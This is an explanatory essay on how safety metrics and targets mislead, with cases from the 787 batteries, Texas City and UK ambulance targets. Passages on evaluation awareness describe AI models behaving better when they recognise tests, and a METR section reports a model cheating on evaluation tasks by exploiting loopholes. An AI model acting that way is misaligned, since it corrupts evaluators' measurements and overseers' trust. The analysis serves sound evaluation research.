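Some checks would reassure a team whether or not the system was safe. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call a safety activity *probatively blind* if it gives people confidence out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. They looked for examples in the official reports on four cases.

In January 2013, batteries failed on two Boeing 787s, and one battery caught fire. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had used CT scans and other inspections to check every battery for defects such as stray debris and wrinkled windings, and had rejected fewer than 1%. Investigators later found that the scanner's resolution was too coarse to show either defect, so a battery with these defects would also have produced a clean scan.

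The same batteries had passed several layers of review. GS Yuasa had driven a nail through one cell to cause a short circuit, and concluded from this single documented test that one cell's failure would not spread. The contractor Thales relied on that conclusion, Boeing relied on Thales, and the regulator reviewed Boeing's analysis. They accepted an estimate that a cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours, but the two incidents happened within the first 52,000 hours. The reviews added no separate measurement because they all relied on the same nail test.

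A sound check can fail too, if people explain away the result. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, the crew tested the cement seal in the well by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe and watching whether it rose. It kept rising, which meant the seal was leaking. The crew attributed this to the surrounding pipe squeezing the drill pipe, and repeated the test on a smaller line, where the pressure stayed low. They accepted that result even though the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The well blew out, killing 11 people.

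Repeating a test until it passes quickly weakens it. If a faulty filter has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five tries. Rae and Alexander also describe teams that decided what counted as acceptable after seeing the result. A team can guard against both problems by writing down, before the test, which results would be bad and how it would respond to them.

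Rae and Alexander chose famous failures and worked backwards, so their cases don't show how common probative blindness is, or how often it does no harm. They suggest causes, such as a strong prior belief that the system is safe, but only as cautious hypotheses.

It is possible to estimate how blind a check is. Let *a* be the chance of a good result if the system is safe, and *b* the chance of the same result if it isn't. Someone who starts with even odds and sees a good result should then believe that the system is safe with probability:

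*a* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose the manager thinks it equally likely that 10 or 100 harmful answers get past the filter each quarter. The filter team's random review of 2,000 conversations has a 99.8% chance of finding none in the first case and a 98% chance in the second, so a clean review should raise her confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to about 50.5%. If the team had a check that a filter letting through 100 harmful answers would pass only one time in five, a clean result would raise her confidence to about 83%.

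### When the tested model changes the reading

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental OpenAI training run.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it takes for real and in none of those it recognises as tests. Evaluators would measure misbehaviour in 9.8% of cases at the start of such a run and 7.9% at the end. The model would look about a fifth safer without any change in how it behaves with real users. Evaluators can report cases with and without signs of awareness separately, but the tests a model recognises are probably more artificial, so the two groups differ in more than awareness. Evaluators who look for awareness in the model's written reasoning will also miss cases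 where it recognises a test but doesn't write that down. Building tests from real traffic should help with both problems.

Cheating distorts a score in a different way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes this cheating as breaking the rules or exploiting loopholes in the tasks.

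METR's estimate of the time horizon was 11.3 hours under its usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success. R&D World reports that discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because this removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

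None of the rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly, so counting the cheating as a failure may understate its ability, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Undetected cheating counts as success under all three rules. If a company used the time horizon as a risk indicator, the choice of rule could determine whether it needed stronger safeguards. With a hypothetical threshold of 40 hours, it would need them under two of the rules but not under METR's usual one. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication, but the post still included the unflattering result.

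### Repair it, narrow the claim or drop it

A metric that fails a check may be worth repairing if the team can find out what went wrong. Bean and colleagues recommend studying the errors to see whether models fail because they lack the property being measured or for an unrelated reason. The filter team, for example, could settle on five attempts per request. It should then repeat the checks and rescore the older filter versions, as it should after any change to the metric's definition. METR could in principle close the loopholes and rerun its tasks, but a model that cheats this often may find new ones.

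If a repair would take too long, the team can keep the number and claim less for it. Bean and colleagues do this with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They consider it a generally valid benchmark of school maths, but want more clarity from anyone who uses it to measure logical reasoning. On a chart, the label "filter effectiveness: 85%" would lead the board to believe something nobody has tested, so "blocks 85% of single-message test requests on the first attempt" is the better label, though clumsy.

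The team should drop a metric from its safety report if no likely result would change anyone's mind. No likely result of the random review, for example, would change anyone's mind about the claim of 10 harmful answers a quarter. If dropping a metric leaves a property with no indicator, the report should list that property as unmeasured, so that somebody can ask why.

Teams may check only the metrics they dislike. Rae and Alexander describe managers holding bad news to a stricter standard than good news. When debris struck the space shuttle Columbia during its last launch, programme managers wanted engineers to prove that the damage was dangerous, not that the shuttle was safe. A team that questions only its poor scores will keep the metrics that make it look good, so it should run the same checks on every metric, ideally before the first real score comes in.

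## Why a target pulls effort away from the goal

An indicator can pass all of these checks and still go wrong once somebody has to reach a target. Suppose the manager announces that the filter must block 90% of planted requests by next year, up from 85%, and that bonuses depend on it. A year later, the team may be spending most of its time on the planted requests and hardly any on hunting for new kinds of attack, even though nobody on the team wants attackers to succeed. This is displacement, the problem that Merton saw in officials who put the rules before their purpose. Several mechanisms can cause it, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

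### Paying for one task and not the other

Displacement can happen even if everyone behaves sensibly and honestly. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts when it can measure only some of them. One of their examples is teaching, where exams measure basic skills much better than they measure curiosity or creative thinking. For the filter team, the measured task is raising the score on planted requests, and the unmeasured task is hunting for new attacks.

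In the model, pay consists of a fixed salary plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. Effort has a personal cost, such as tiredness, which rises more steeply the more of it people do. People also do some unmeasured work without extra pay, because they enjoy part of their job. To find the best rate, consider what happens if the company raises it just enough to get one more unit of effort on the measured task:

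1. The company gains the value of that unit, B₁. If the tasks compete for the same hours, it also loses some hunting. The team gives up C₁₂/C₂₂ units of hunting, each worth B₂, so the net gain is B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂.
2. The team bears the cost of the extra effort. People work on a rewarded task until another unit is no longer worth the reward, so this cost equals the rate, *a*₁. The company pays for it in the end, because it has to offer a job that people will accept.
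3. The team also bears more risk, because the score depends partly on luck. The rate has to rise by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂ to get the extra unit, and compensating people for the added risk costs *r*·*s*²·*a*₁ times that rise.

At the best rate, the gain in step 1 equals the costs in steps 2 and 3. Solving for *a*₁ gives:

*a*₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + *r*·*s*²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The symbols have these meanings:

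- *a*₁ is the extra pay for each unit of measured performance.
- B₁ and B₂ are the values to the company of one more unit of effort on the measured and the unmeasured task.
- C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly another unit of effort on each task becomes more costly as people do more of that task.
- C₁₂ describes how much effort on one task raises the cost of another unit of effort on the other. It is positive if the tasks compete and negative if they help each other.
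- *r* is the team's dislike of risk, and *s*² is the variance of the luck in the measured score.

In the table, B₁, B₂, C₁₁, C₂₂ and *r*·*s*² equal 1, and C₁₂ varies. In the last column, *s*² is zero instead, as if the score involved no luck.

| Relation between the tasks | C₁₂ | Best rate | Best rate with a perfectly precise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| They help each other | −0.5 | 0.86 | 1.50 |
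| They are unrelated | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| They compete | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| They compete strongly | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

If the tasks are unrelated, the company should pay the team half of what its measured work is worth, and risk is the only reason not to pay the full value. If the tasks compete strongly, it should pay only 8%. Planting more requests would make the filter team's score more precise, but even a perfectly precise score would raise the share to only 10%, because the score doesn't cover the hunting at all.

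At C₁₂ = 0.5, the best rate falls from 0.29 to zero if a unit of hunting is worth twice as much as a unit of work on the score. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why homeowners who hire a builder to remodel rarely offer a bonus for finishing on time. Punctuality is easy to measure, unlike attention to detail. They show that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, and both parts draw on the same attention, the best contract pays a fixed sum, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

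The manager can't look up C₁₂ for a real team, but she can ask its members what they would stop doing to raise the score by five points. If they would stop hunting, the bonus should be small or zero. If they would instead build a tool for searching past conversations, which also makes hunting easier, a larger bonus is reasonable. She could also split the work, so that some people improve the score and others only hunt. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the rest to another, and attach strong rewards only to the first job.

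Removing the bonus may not remove the incentive. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) points out that employees want to impress their superiors and learn from performance indicators what management wants. An indicator can therefore have a surprisingly strong effect even with a modest bonus or none. If the manager presents the planted-request score to the board every quarter and never mentions hunting, the team will probably conclude that the score matters more.

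Holmström also describes a variation in which the employer wants only one task done, but a second task also raises the score. The filter team could make the filter better at recognising attacks or tune it to the testers' favourite phrases. Suppose both tasks raise the score equally and take the same effort, and each further gain on either task takes steadily more effort. The team will then do equal amounts of both. The best rate is half the value of a real improvement, and at the full value the wasted effort cancels out the whole benefit. Luck plays no part in this version, so a team can be rewarded for useless work even when the score is perfectly precise.

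### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The multitask model explains why people redirect their effort, but a measure can fail even when nobody redirects effort. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways the relationship between a measure and a goal breaks down under pressure, and note that the four often occur together.

**Regressional.** Selecting for a high score also selects for errors that happen to raise it. Suppose the filter team builds 20 versions of the filter, each of which blocks 85% of attacks, and tests each on a fresh set of 200 requests. The best score will typically be nearly 90%. If the team launches that version and reports its score, it will claim an improvement of almost five percentage points that doesn't exist.

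A simple model shows how much of a high score reflects true quality. The measure is M = G + error, where G is the true quality and both G and the error are expressed as deviations from their averages. If G and the error are independent and normally distributed, the expected true value is the score multiplied by the variance of G divided by the variance of M. When G and the error have equal variance, this ratio is one half, so a score of 3 implies an expected true value of 1.5. With a better test that had a quarter of the error variance, the same score would imply an expected true value of 2.4.

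Not everyone agrees that this belongs under Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the most fundamental variant, because no imperfect measure can avoid it. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of their scheme, objects that this is just the ordinary error of an imperfect measure, whereas the law suggests that something has gone unexpectedly wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it seems the easiest variant to beat, because statistics can correct for it. The correction keeps the manager from expecting a 3, but the filter is still only a 1.5.

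**Extremal.** A relationship that holds over the usual range may not hold outside it. Suppose the filter team has had fewer repeat attacks in quarters when it reviewed suspicious conversations within three days than when it took ten. If the manager then sets a target of one hour, reviewers can meet it only by skimming, which makes their reviews worse. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes of such failures. The team may have learned too simple a rule from limited data, or the process itself may change beyond some point. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* notes that this variant is harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the change can be sharp, with no sign of it in the usual range.

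In the **causal** case, the indicator goes together with the goal but does not cause it. Suppose reviewers who write long notes find more harmful answers, because careful people do both. If the manager requires at least 200 words per review, she will get longer notes but no more care. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from AI training. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a program that learns to score answers may reward length, and selecting for its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. The manager could test whether writing more helps by asking a random half of the reviewers to do it and checking whether they find more harmful answers than the other half.

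**Adversarial.** Other people may act on the measure to serve their own goals. Attackers, for example, can look for methods that the planted requests don't cover. A reward can also create the problem. If the company pays contractors for each successful attack they report, one could find a single weakness and submit 50 variations of it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

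### When the best scores mean nothing

In the model M = G + error, a score of 3 was still a good sign because it implied a true value of 1.5. This depends on the error having a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. If a normally distributed quantity is at least 4 standard deviations above average, the chance that it is at least 5 above is less than 1%. Other quantities have *heavy tails*, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. In one such distribution, the chance of exceeding a value is inversely proportional to the cube of that value, so a quantity that is at least 4 has about a 50% chance of being at least 5.

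The likeliest explanation for a very high score depends on how true quality and error are distributed. If both are normally distributed, the score most likely comes from a good filter with some luck, because a huge amount of either would be too improbable. If the error has much heavier tails than the true quality, the score most likely comes from one huge error.

The filter team could have a similar problem if it let a program generate and test new versions of the filter. Suppose that in one version in 1,000, a fault in the test software records every request as blocked. If the team tries ten versions, there is only a 1% chance that any of them has the fault, so the version with the highest score is probably a good filter. If it tries 10,000, about ten will score 100% because of the fault, and their true quality will be average. If the fault occurs mainly in versions that crash a lot, those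 ten will be worse than average.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general result, assuming that the error is independent of the goal. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the expected value of the goal returns to its ordinary average as the required score rises. If the error's tail is lighter than an exponential curve and the goal has no upper limit, the expected value of the goal rises without limit. Under these assumptions, the worst outcome is that selection achieves nothing, so the title overstates the result. A commenter made this complaint on an earlier post about the work, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*.

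*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top scorers. If the measure's errors are normally distributed, this correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. If the errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, and the goal has an upper limit, the correlation can become negative. Someone choosing among the top scorers would then do better, on average, to pick one with a lower score.

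They derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when errors follow a power law. If the measure and the goal have an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting a group smaller than about the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures don't apply to every heavy-tailed case. In one of their examples, where the goal also had a heavy tail, the rule put the limit at about one in 256, but the correlation didn't turn negative until about one in 4 million.

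A simulation in the same paper shows that choosing the option that scores best on a measure can give a result far from the best, even when the measure correlates well with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang generated 100,000 versions of a program that recommends content to a user. Their measure underestimated how much past recommendations would shift the user's tastes, but its correlation with the goal was still 0.8. The version that scored best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while another version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't treat this toy example as compelling evidence about real systems.

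#### Errors that depend on the goal

The assumption that errors are independent of the goal is often implausible. One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives the example of an expert who judges written proposals. The expert's errors on ordinary proposals may be fairly random, but a proposal designed to manipulate the expert could score highly because it is bad.

Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption in 2025 and analysed two cases. In the first, the goal and the error are both normally distributed and may be related. As long as the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising with the measure, even though the correlation between the two goes to zero among the top scorers. They call this outcome "benign".

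The condition about variance matters. If the error has four times the variance of the goal and a correlation of −0.75 with it, the same arithmetic gives an expected true value of −0.75 for a score of 3. This could happen if a regulator compared companies that wrote their own tests, and the companies with the weakest filters chose by far the easiest tests.

In their second case, the error has a heavy tail and its largest values tend to occur where the goal is low. Raising the required score then drives the goal towards its minimum, and does so faster when the tail of the error is lighter, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. Doubling the required score cuts the expected goal to a quarter with one setting of the model, and to an eighth with a lighter tail. This is a single constructed example, but it means a team can't judge the danger from the size of the largest errors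 alone.

A counterexample on the page of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* makes a similar point with normal errors. Suppose the true values of filters have a standard deviation of 1, and the test adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. A score of 10 then implies an expected true value of 2. Now suppose the error is removed for every filter whose true value is more than one standard deviation from average in either direction. The test is more accurate, but a score of 10 now implies an expected true value of only about 0.6, because nearly all such scores come from ordinary filters with large errors.

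#### Are real errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source *reward models*, which are programs that score a chat model's answers during training, to see whether their errors were light-tailed. They did this partly by scoring 30,000 random sequences of text and 16,000 answers from a chat model. One set of results was ambiguous, but overall the scores looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. Kwa and colleagues warn that the errors are probably not independent of the goal, and that future reward models may behave differently.

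They also studied a common precaution in training, penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. This precaution can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, because the model can get a very high average score by exploiting a huge error on rare occasions and otherwise behaving as before, which hardly changes its overall behaviour.

A measure that has worked well may stop working when a more capable agent starts to pursue it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalizes this as Goldilocks' law. Some measures improve results even with very little information about the true goal, provided the agent pursuing them is limited enough. But a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the measure contains an astronomical amount of information. The filter team isn't facing that kind of catastrophe, but it should recheck its score if it replaces hand-tuning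 with an automated search, because the search will find errors in the test that no engineer would have found.

### Forgetting what the measure was for

People can also lose sight of the difference between the measure and the goal, which accounting researchers call *surrogation*. An engineer in the multitask model knows that she is neglecting the hunt and does it because the score pays better, whereas an engineer who has fallen into surrogation thinks a higher score means a safer filter, so she doesn't notice the neglect. This can happen even when pay doesn't depend on the score. The usual psychological explanation is that people unknowingly replace a hard question, such as how safe the filter is, with an easier one, such as what it scored.

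Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) tested how pay affects this in an experiment reported in *Lost in Translation*. Participants acted as managers carrying out a company's strategy. Those whose pay depended on a single measure of the strategy were more likely to treat that measure as the strategy itself than those whose pay depended on several measures. A plausible reason is that several measures sometimes give conflicting results, which reminds people that none of them is the goal. A laboratory experiment can't show how strong the effect would be among engineers who work with the filter every day.

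Cancelling a bonus should help with the problem in the multitask model, but it may do little for people who already believe the score is the goal. The manager could check for this surrogation by telling the team about an attack that the planted requests don't cover. If the team's first response is that the attack won't affect the score, surrogation has probably occurred. Showing the team real attacks that got through, alongside the score, may help.

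### What the models leave out

People are more complicated than most of these models assume. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for some professional pride, since their workers do a certain amount without extra pay, but in their model a bonus can't change how much people care about the work. If a bonus led the filter team to see its job as reaching a number, the best bonus rate would be lower than the formula gives. If the engineers were proud enough of the hunting to protect it whatever the bonus, the tasks would compete less for their effort and a higher rate would do less damage.

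The basic model also describes a single choice of effort and a fixed formula for pay, whereas a manager and her team deal with each other for years. She can read what the hunters found, ask how they found it, and take that into account when she next decides on promotions. Economists call such informal arrangements *relational contracts*, and Holmström mentions them as support for a firm's rules and practices. They let a company reward work that scores don't measure, but people have to trust that the manager will keep her word and still be there to do so. Holmström adds that the prospect of promotion can distort effort much as a bonus does, because some work is more visible than other work.

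For safety work, the formula's most serious omission may be uncertainty about B₂, the value of the unmeasured task. Nobody knows how much harm the next undiscovered attack would do, and a manager who has never seen a serious one could easily set B₂ too low. If the tasks compete strongly (C₁₂ = 0.9) and she values hunting at half its true worth, the formula gives a rate of 0.46 when the best rate is 0.08.

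## What happened when indicators carried rewards and penalties

The multitask model predicts that rewards will lead people to neglect unrewarded work. Rewards have also led people to alter records, and they may lead people to publish only their best results. One refinery paid rewards based on an indicator that had little to do with its main danger.

### Texas City: a good score on the wrong hazard

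On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial accidents, concluded that what BP measured and rewarded was one of the organisational causes.

At a refinery, *process safety* covers hazards from the materials the plant processes, such as a leak of flammable vapour that could explode. *Personal safety* covers falls, crushed hands, vehicle accidents and other events that usually hurt one person. Most injuries come from personal hazards, so a plant's injury rate mainly reflects personal safety.

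According to CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), "cost leadership" determined 50% of the workforce's bonus and safety determined 10%. In 2003 and 2004, the only safety measure in the bonus was the recordable injury rate, which is hard to interpret even for personal safety when there are few injuries. In senior managers' individual contracts, health, safety and environmental measures typically made up less than 20% of the total, and none covered process safety.

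Hopkins's *Thinking about process safety indicators* reports, citing the CSB, that the site's recordable injury rate before the explosion was one third of the industry average. In July 2004 the site's managers told the head of BP's refining and marketing business that the rate was their "best ever". Meanwhile, leaks and spills rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. A furnace pipe ruptured in March 2004 and caused a $30 million fire. A contractor died in a fall in May, and in September hot water and steam burned three workers, two of them fatally. The recordable injury rate excludes deaths, however, and BP increased the site's bonuses that year.

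Hopkins argues that BP was measuring the wrong hazard, because its injury rate measured personal safety. The Baker panel had blamed BP's reliance on lagging indicators, but in his view a leading indicator of personal safety, such as the share of staff trained to use ladders, would have been no better.

A site can achieve an excellent injury rate without gaming it while its pipes corrode, because a worker who holds the handrail really is less likely to fall. Similarly, if the filter team's bonus depended on how often users complained about rude replies, the team could earn it honestly by eliminating the rudeness, and attackers would still get as much help as before.

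There may have been some gaming too. The site's 2005 safety plan listed "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" as a key risk, so the true injury rate could have been higher than the reported one. But even an accurate injury rate wouldn't have shown the state of the pipes.

#### What a 10% weight could do

Holmström's point that an indicator can have a strong effect even with a modest bonus may explain why a 10% weight mattered even though no individual could do much to change the whole refinery's results. Hopkins suggests that a bonus also has symbolic value, because people take it as a sign that they have done well. He thinks this is the main effect on the most senior executives, whose income from shares can far exceed any safety bonus.

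The site's bonus formula had also once included a process safety measure, the share of "action items" (fixes required after reviews and investigations) that staff closed on time. CSB reports that this share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%. The manager responsible for process safety said it had fallen since the site took the measure out of the formula in 2003. That is one person's explanation, and a shortage of money for repairs could also explain some of the fall. The 95% may also overstate how well the site was doing, since staff can close an item by doing the work badly.

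The injury rate probably did the most harm among senior executives. One of them told the CSB that BP's leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. Consultants who surveyed the site shortly before the explosion found that managers paid closer attention to individual safety because it counted for or against them during their time in the job. The consequences of putting off work on equipment might not come until someone else held the job.

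The indicator's contribution to the explosion is harder to establish. Maintenance spending had fallen by 41% between 1992 and 1999, and BP's executives had many warnings that did not depend on any indicator. A 2002 study raised serious concerns about a major incident, and the 2005 safety plan warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. Executives who didn't act on these warnings might not have acted on a better indicator either. The evidence supports the narrower claim that good injury figures gave them a reason to wait.

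The practice continued after the explosion. At a public hearing held by CSB (2012), board member Mark Griffon said that in its investigations the board still found companies linking bonuses to injury rates.

### The eight-minute ambulance target

Ambulance response times look like a much better indicator, because a patient whose heart has stopped needs help quickly. All four countries of the United Kingdom adopted the same target of reaching 75% of "category A" calls, which may be immediately life-threatening, within 8 minutes. The deadline was 2001 in England and Wales, 2005 in Northern Ireland and 2007–08 in Scotland. English officials said meeting the target could save up to 1,800 lives a year among people under 75 with acute heart attacks.

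Only England attached serious consequences to the target. From 2002 to 2005, its government published a rating of zero to three stars for each ambulance service. A service that reached fewer than 65% of category A calls in time got zero stars, and its chief executive could lose their job. The threat was credible because six of the twelve hospitals rated zero stars in 2001 had lost their chief executives.

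Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, compared the results. In England, the number of services that met a standard depended heavily on what the star ratings rewarded:

| Standard | Role in the star ratings | Services meeting it, 2000–01 (of 32) | Services meeting it, 2004–05 (of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 26 |
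| 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 | 25 |
| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Minor target until 2004 | 13 | 7 |
| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

The third row isn't a perfect comparison, because the standard covered a narrower group of calls for the last six months. Even so, 18 services met it in 2001–02, and the number fell every year after that.

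The Welsh ambulance service missed the 75% target, and the government lowered it to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005. The service missed the lower targets too. Scotland also reached fewer than 60% of category A calls in time from 2004, and Northern Ireland reached 51% in 2005–06.

#### What the records showed

If staff record response times honestly, a chart of them should decline unevenly after its peak, with no abrupt change at 8 minutes. Inspectors from England's Commission for Health Improvement found charts with a spike at 8 minutes and a sudden drop just after it. This strongly suggested that staff had changed times of slightly over 8 minutes to slightly under. Around a third of English services had "corrected" times this way. One service had a spike at every minute, but only because staff often rounded to the nearest minute.

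The inspectors estimated that the most dramatic corrections improved a service's performance by at most 6%. Performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999, so Bevan and Hamblin conclude that much of the improvement was real.

That estimate covers only altered times. Services could also raise the figure in other ways, such as reclassifying calls. Suppose a service gets 300 category A calls and reaches 200 of them in time, or 67%. If staff later reclassify 40 of the late calls as less urgent, the result becomes 200 out of 260, or 77%, and the service meets the target without any ambulance arriving sooner. Services had a lot of room to do this because each decided for itself what belonged in category A. The share of emergency calls they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

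The start of the clock was also open to interpretation. The official rule was to start it once staff had taken the details of the call. If that took 90 seconds, an ambulance that arrived nine minutes after the caller got through had a recorded time of seven and a half minutes. Some services started the clock later than others, so patients could have waited longer at one service than at another with the same recorded time.

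Many staff alleged that their services reclassified calls, but the inspectors found hard evidence of it only once. In 2006, whistle-blowers at one service prompted an audit, which found that six of the 31 services had failed to record response times accurately. Some had started the clock late, and others had changed a call's category after the job was done. Auditors later found that control room staff in Wiltshire had altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The inspectors had named Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier.

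#### Three ways in which targets distort work

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares England's system with Soviet production targets and borrows three terms from studies of Soviet factories.

A *ratchet effect* occurs when managers expect this year's result to become next year's target, so they avoid doing too well. In the economist Alec Nove's words, "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". If the filter team expects a score of 95% to lead to a target of 97%, it may stop at 91%. England's ambulance target stayed at 75%, so services had little reason to hold back in this way. But a study of English health care in the 1990s found clear ratchet effects in cost targets.

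A *threshold effect* is a crowding of results around the target. Organisations below the target have a reason to improve, while those above it can let their performance slip without penalty. The same incentive applies to single cases. A study of cardiac arrests in Scotland estimated that survival would have risen from 6% to 8% if crews had arrived in 8 minutes, and to 10% if they had arrived in 5. But the target gave an ambulance service as much credit for arriving in 7 minutes 59 seconds as for arriving in 5 minutes, and none for arriving in 8 minutes 1 second. Staff told inspectors that a response taking 8.01 minutes counted as a failure even if the patient was saved.

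Bevan and Hood think ambulance services tried to reach 75% but not to exceed it. The evidence for this is mixed. The highest result in England was between 86% and 88% in every year from 2000–01 to 2004–05, so there is no sign that the best-performing services slipped back.

These two effects make it hard to set a target. A single target for everyone avoids the ratchet effect but gives the best performers no reason to improve. Basing each organisation's target on its own past results gives the best performers something to aim for, but also a reason to hold back.

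The neglect of unmeasured work that the multitask model describes is also called *output distortion*. Some ambulance services allegedly moved vehicles from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more calls within 8 minutes. One hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and that is probably an underestimate.

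#### What a met target leaves open

Suppose the filter team reaches its target of blocking 90% of planted requests. Following Bevan and Hood, there are four possibilities, and the manager can't tell them apart from the score:

1. The filter has improved, and so has the rest of the team's work.
2. The filter blocks more attacks of the kinds that the testers plant, but the team has stopped hunting for new ones.
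3. The filter has learned to recognise the testers' phrasing and stops no more real attacks than before.
4. The filter still blocks 85%, and somebody has reclassified enough of the misses as harmless.

Gaming is a problem even if most teams are honest, because the manager doesn't know which ones are. Bevan and Hood add that honest managers who see others gain from gaming may start to do it too. They also found that the government hardly looked for gaming, although much of the data came from the organisations it was rating.

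#### Did the target do any good?

Bevan and Hamblin argue that penalties improved performance. England was the only UK country that punished ambulance services for missing the response target, and the only one that met it. Hospital waiting times followed a similar pattern. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than 12 months for planned treatment, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Bevan and Hamblin also describe real changes behind the ambulance figures. Essex improved its staffing and bought new vehicles, and London carried out an improvement plan while its figure rose from 40% to 75.1%. They argue that a system nobody has a reason to game probably wouldn't be taken seriously enough to have any effect, so it is better to keep the pressure and build in defences against gaming.

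Critics of the ratings start with the gaming. Bevan and Hood accept that reported performance improved dramatically, but say nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine or how much worse the unmeasured work became. Other critics said the ratings damaged morale and that meeting the target would not necessarily save more lives.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Gwyn Bevan co-wrote both papers, and both say the system needed much better checks. His co-author Richard Hamblin worked for the Healthcare Commission, which issued the later star ratings, so he had a stake in how the system was judged.

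Wales is the fairest comparison, because it had the same deadline as England. Auditors found that English rules would have put only 0.6% more Welsh calls in category A, and that the Welsh service spent more per person than rural English services. But the Welsh service had old ambulances, rigid shifts and poor management, and it's unclear how far the lack of penalties caused these problems. English services also had a stronger motive to make their figures look better than they were, and doing so would exaggerate the difference between the countries.

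English ambulances probably did get faster, though by an uncertain amount. Response times don't show whether more patients survived. Bevan and Hamblin wanted services to also report how often crews restarted a patient's heart, partly because a big improvement in response times with no change in that figure would be a reason to check the records.

### Private tests and a public ranking

An organisation that can take a measurement many times and choose which result to publish will tend to publish a score that is too high, even if it records every result accurately.

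Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated this in Chatbot Arena, which had become the most influential public ranking of chat models. Visitors to its website typed a request, read answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. A statistical method turned the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. The ranking was meant to show which models people would find best in general. A high place brought attention from the press and the industry, though there was no bonus for coming first.

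The operators let some developers test several versions of a model under false names and publish a score for only the one they preferred. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested 10. Meta's total was 43 when they included a separate ranking for models that process images. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew about the option.

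#### How much can choosing the best one add?

The highest of several scores usually includes some luck, as in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Here, the luck lies in which visitors happened to vote. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

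The margins of error on the identical copies were about 20 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies with similar margins would score about 20 points too high on average. The paper's simulations used versions that differed in quality, but its figures for the gain conflict. One passage gives roughly 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20.

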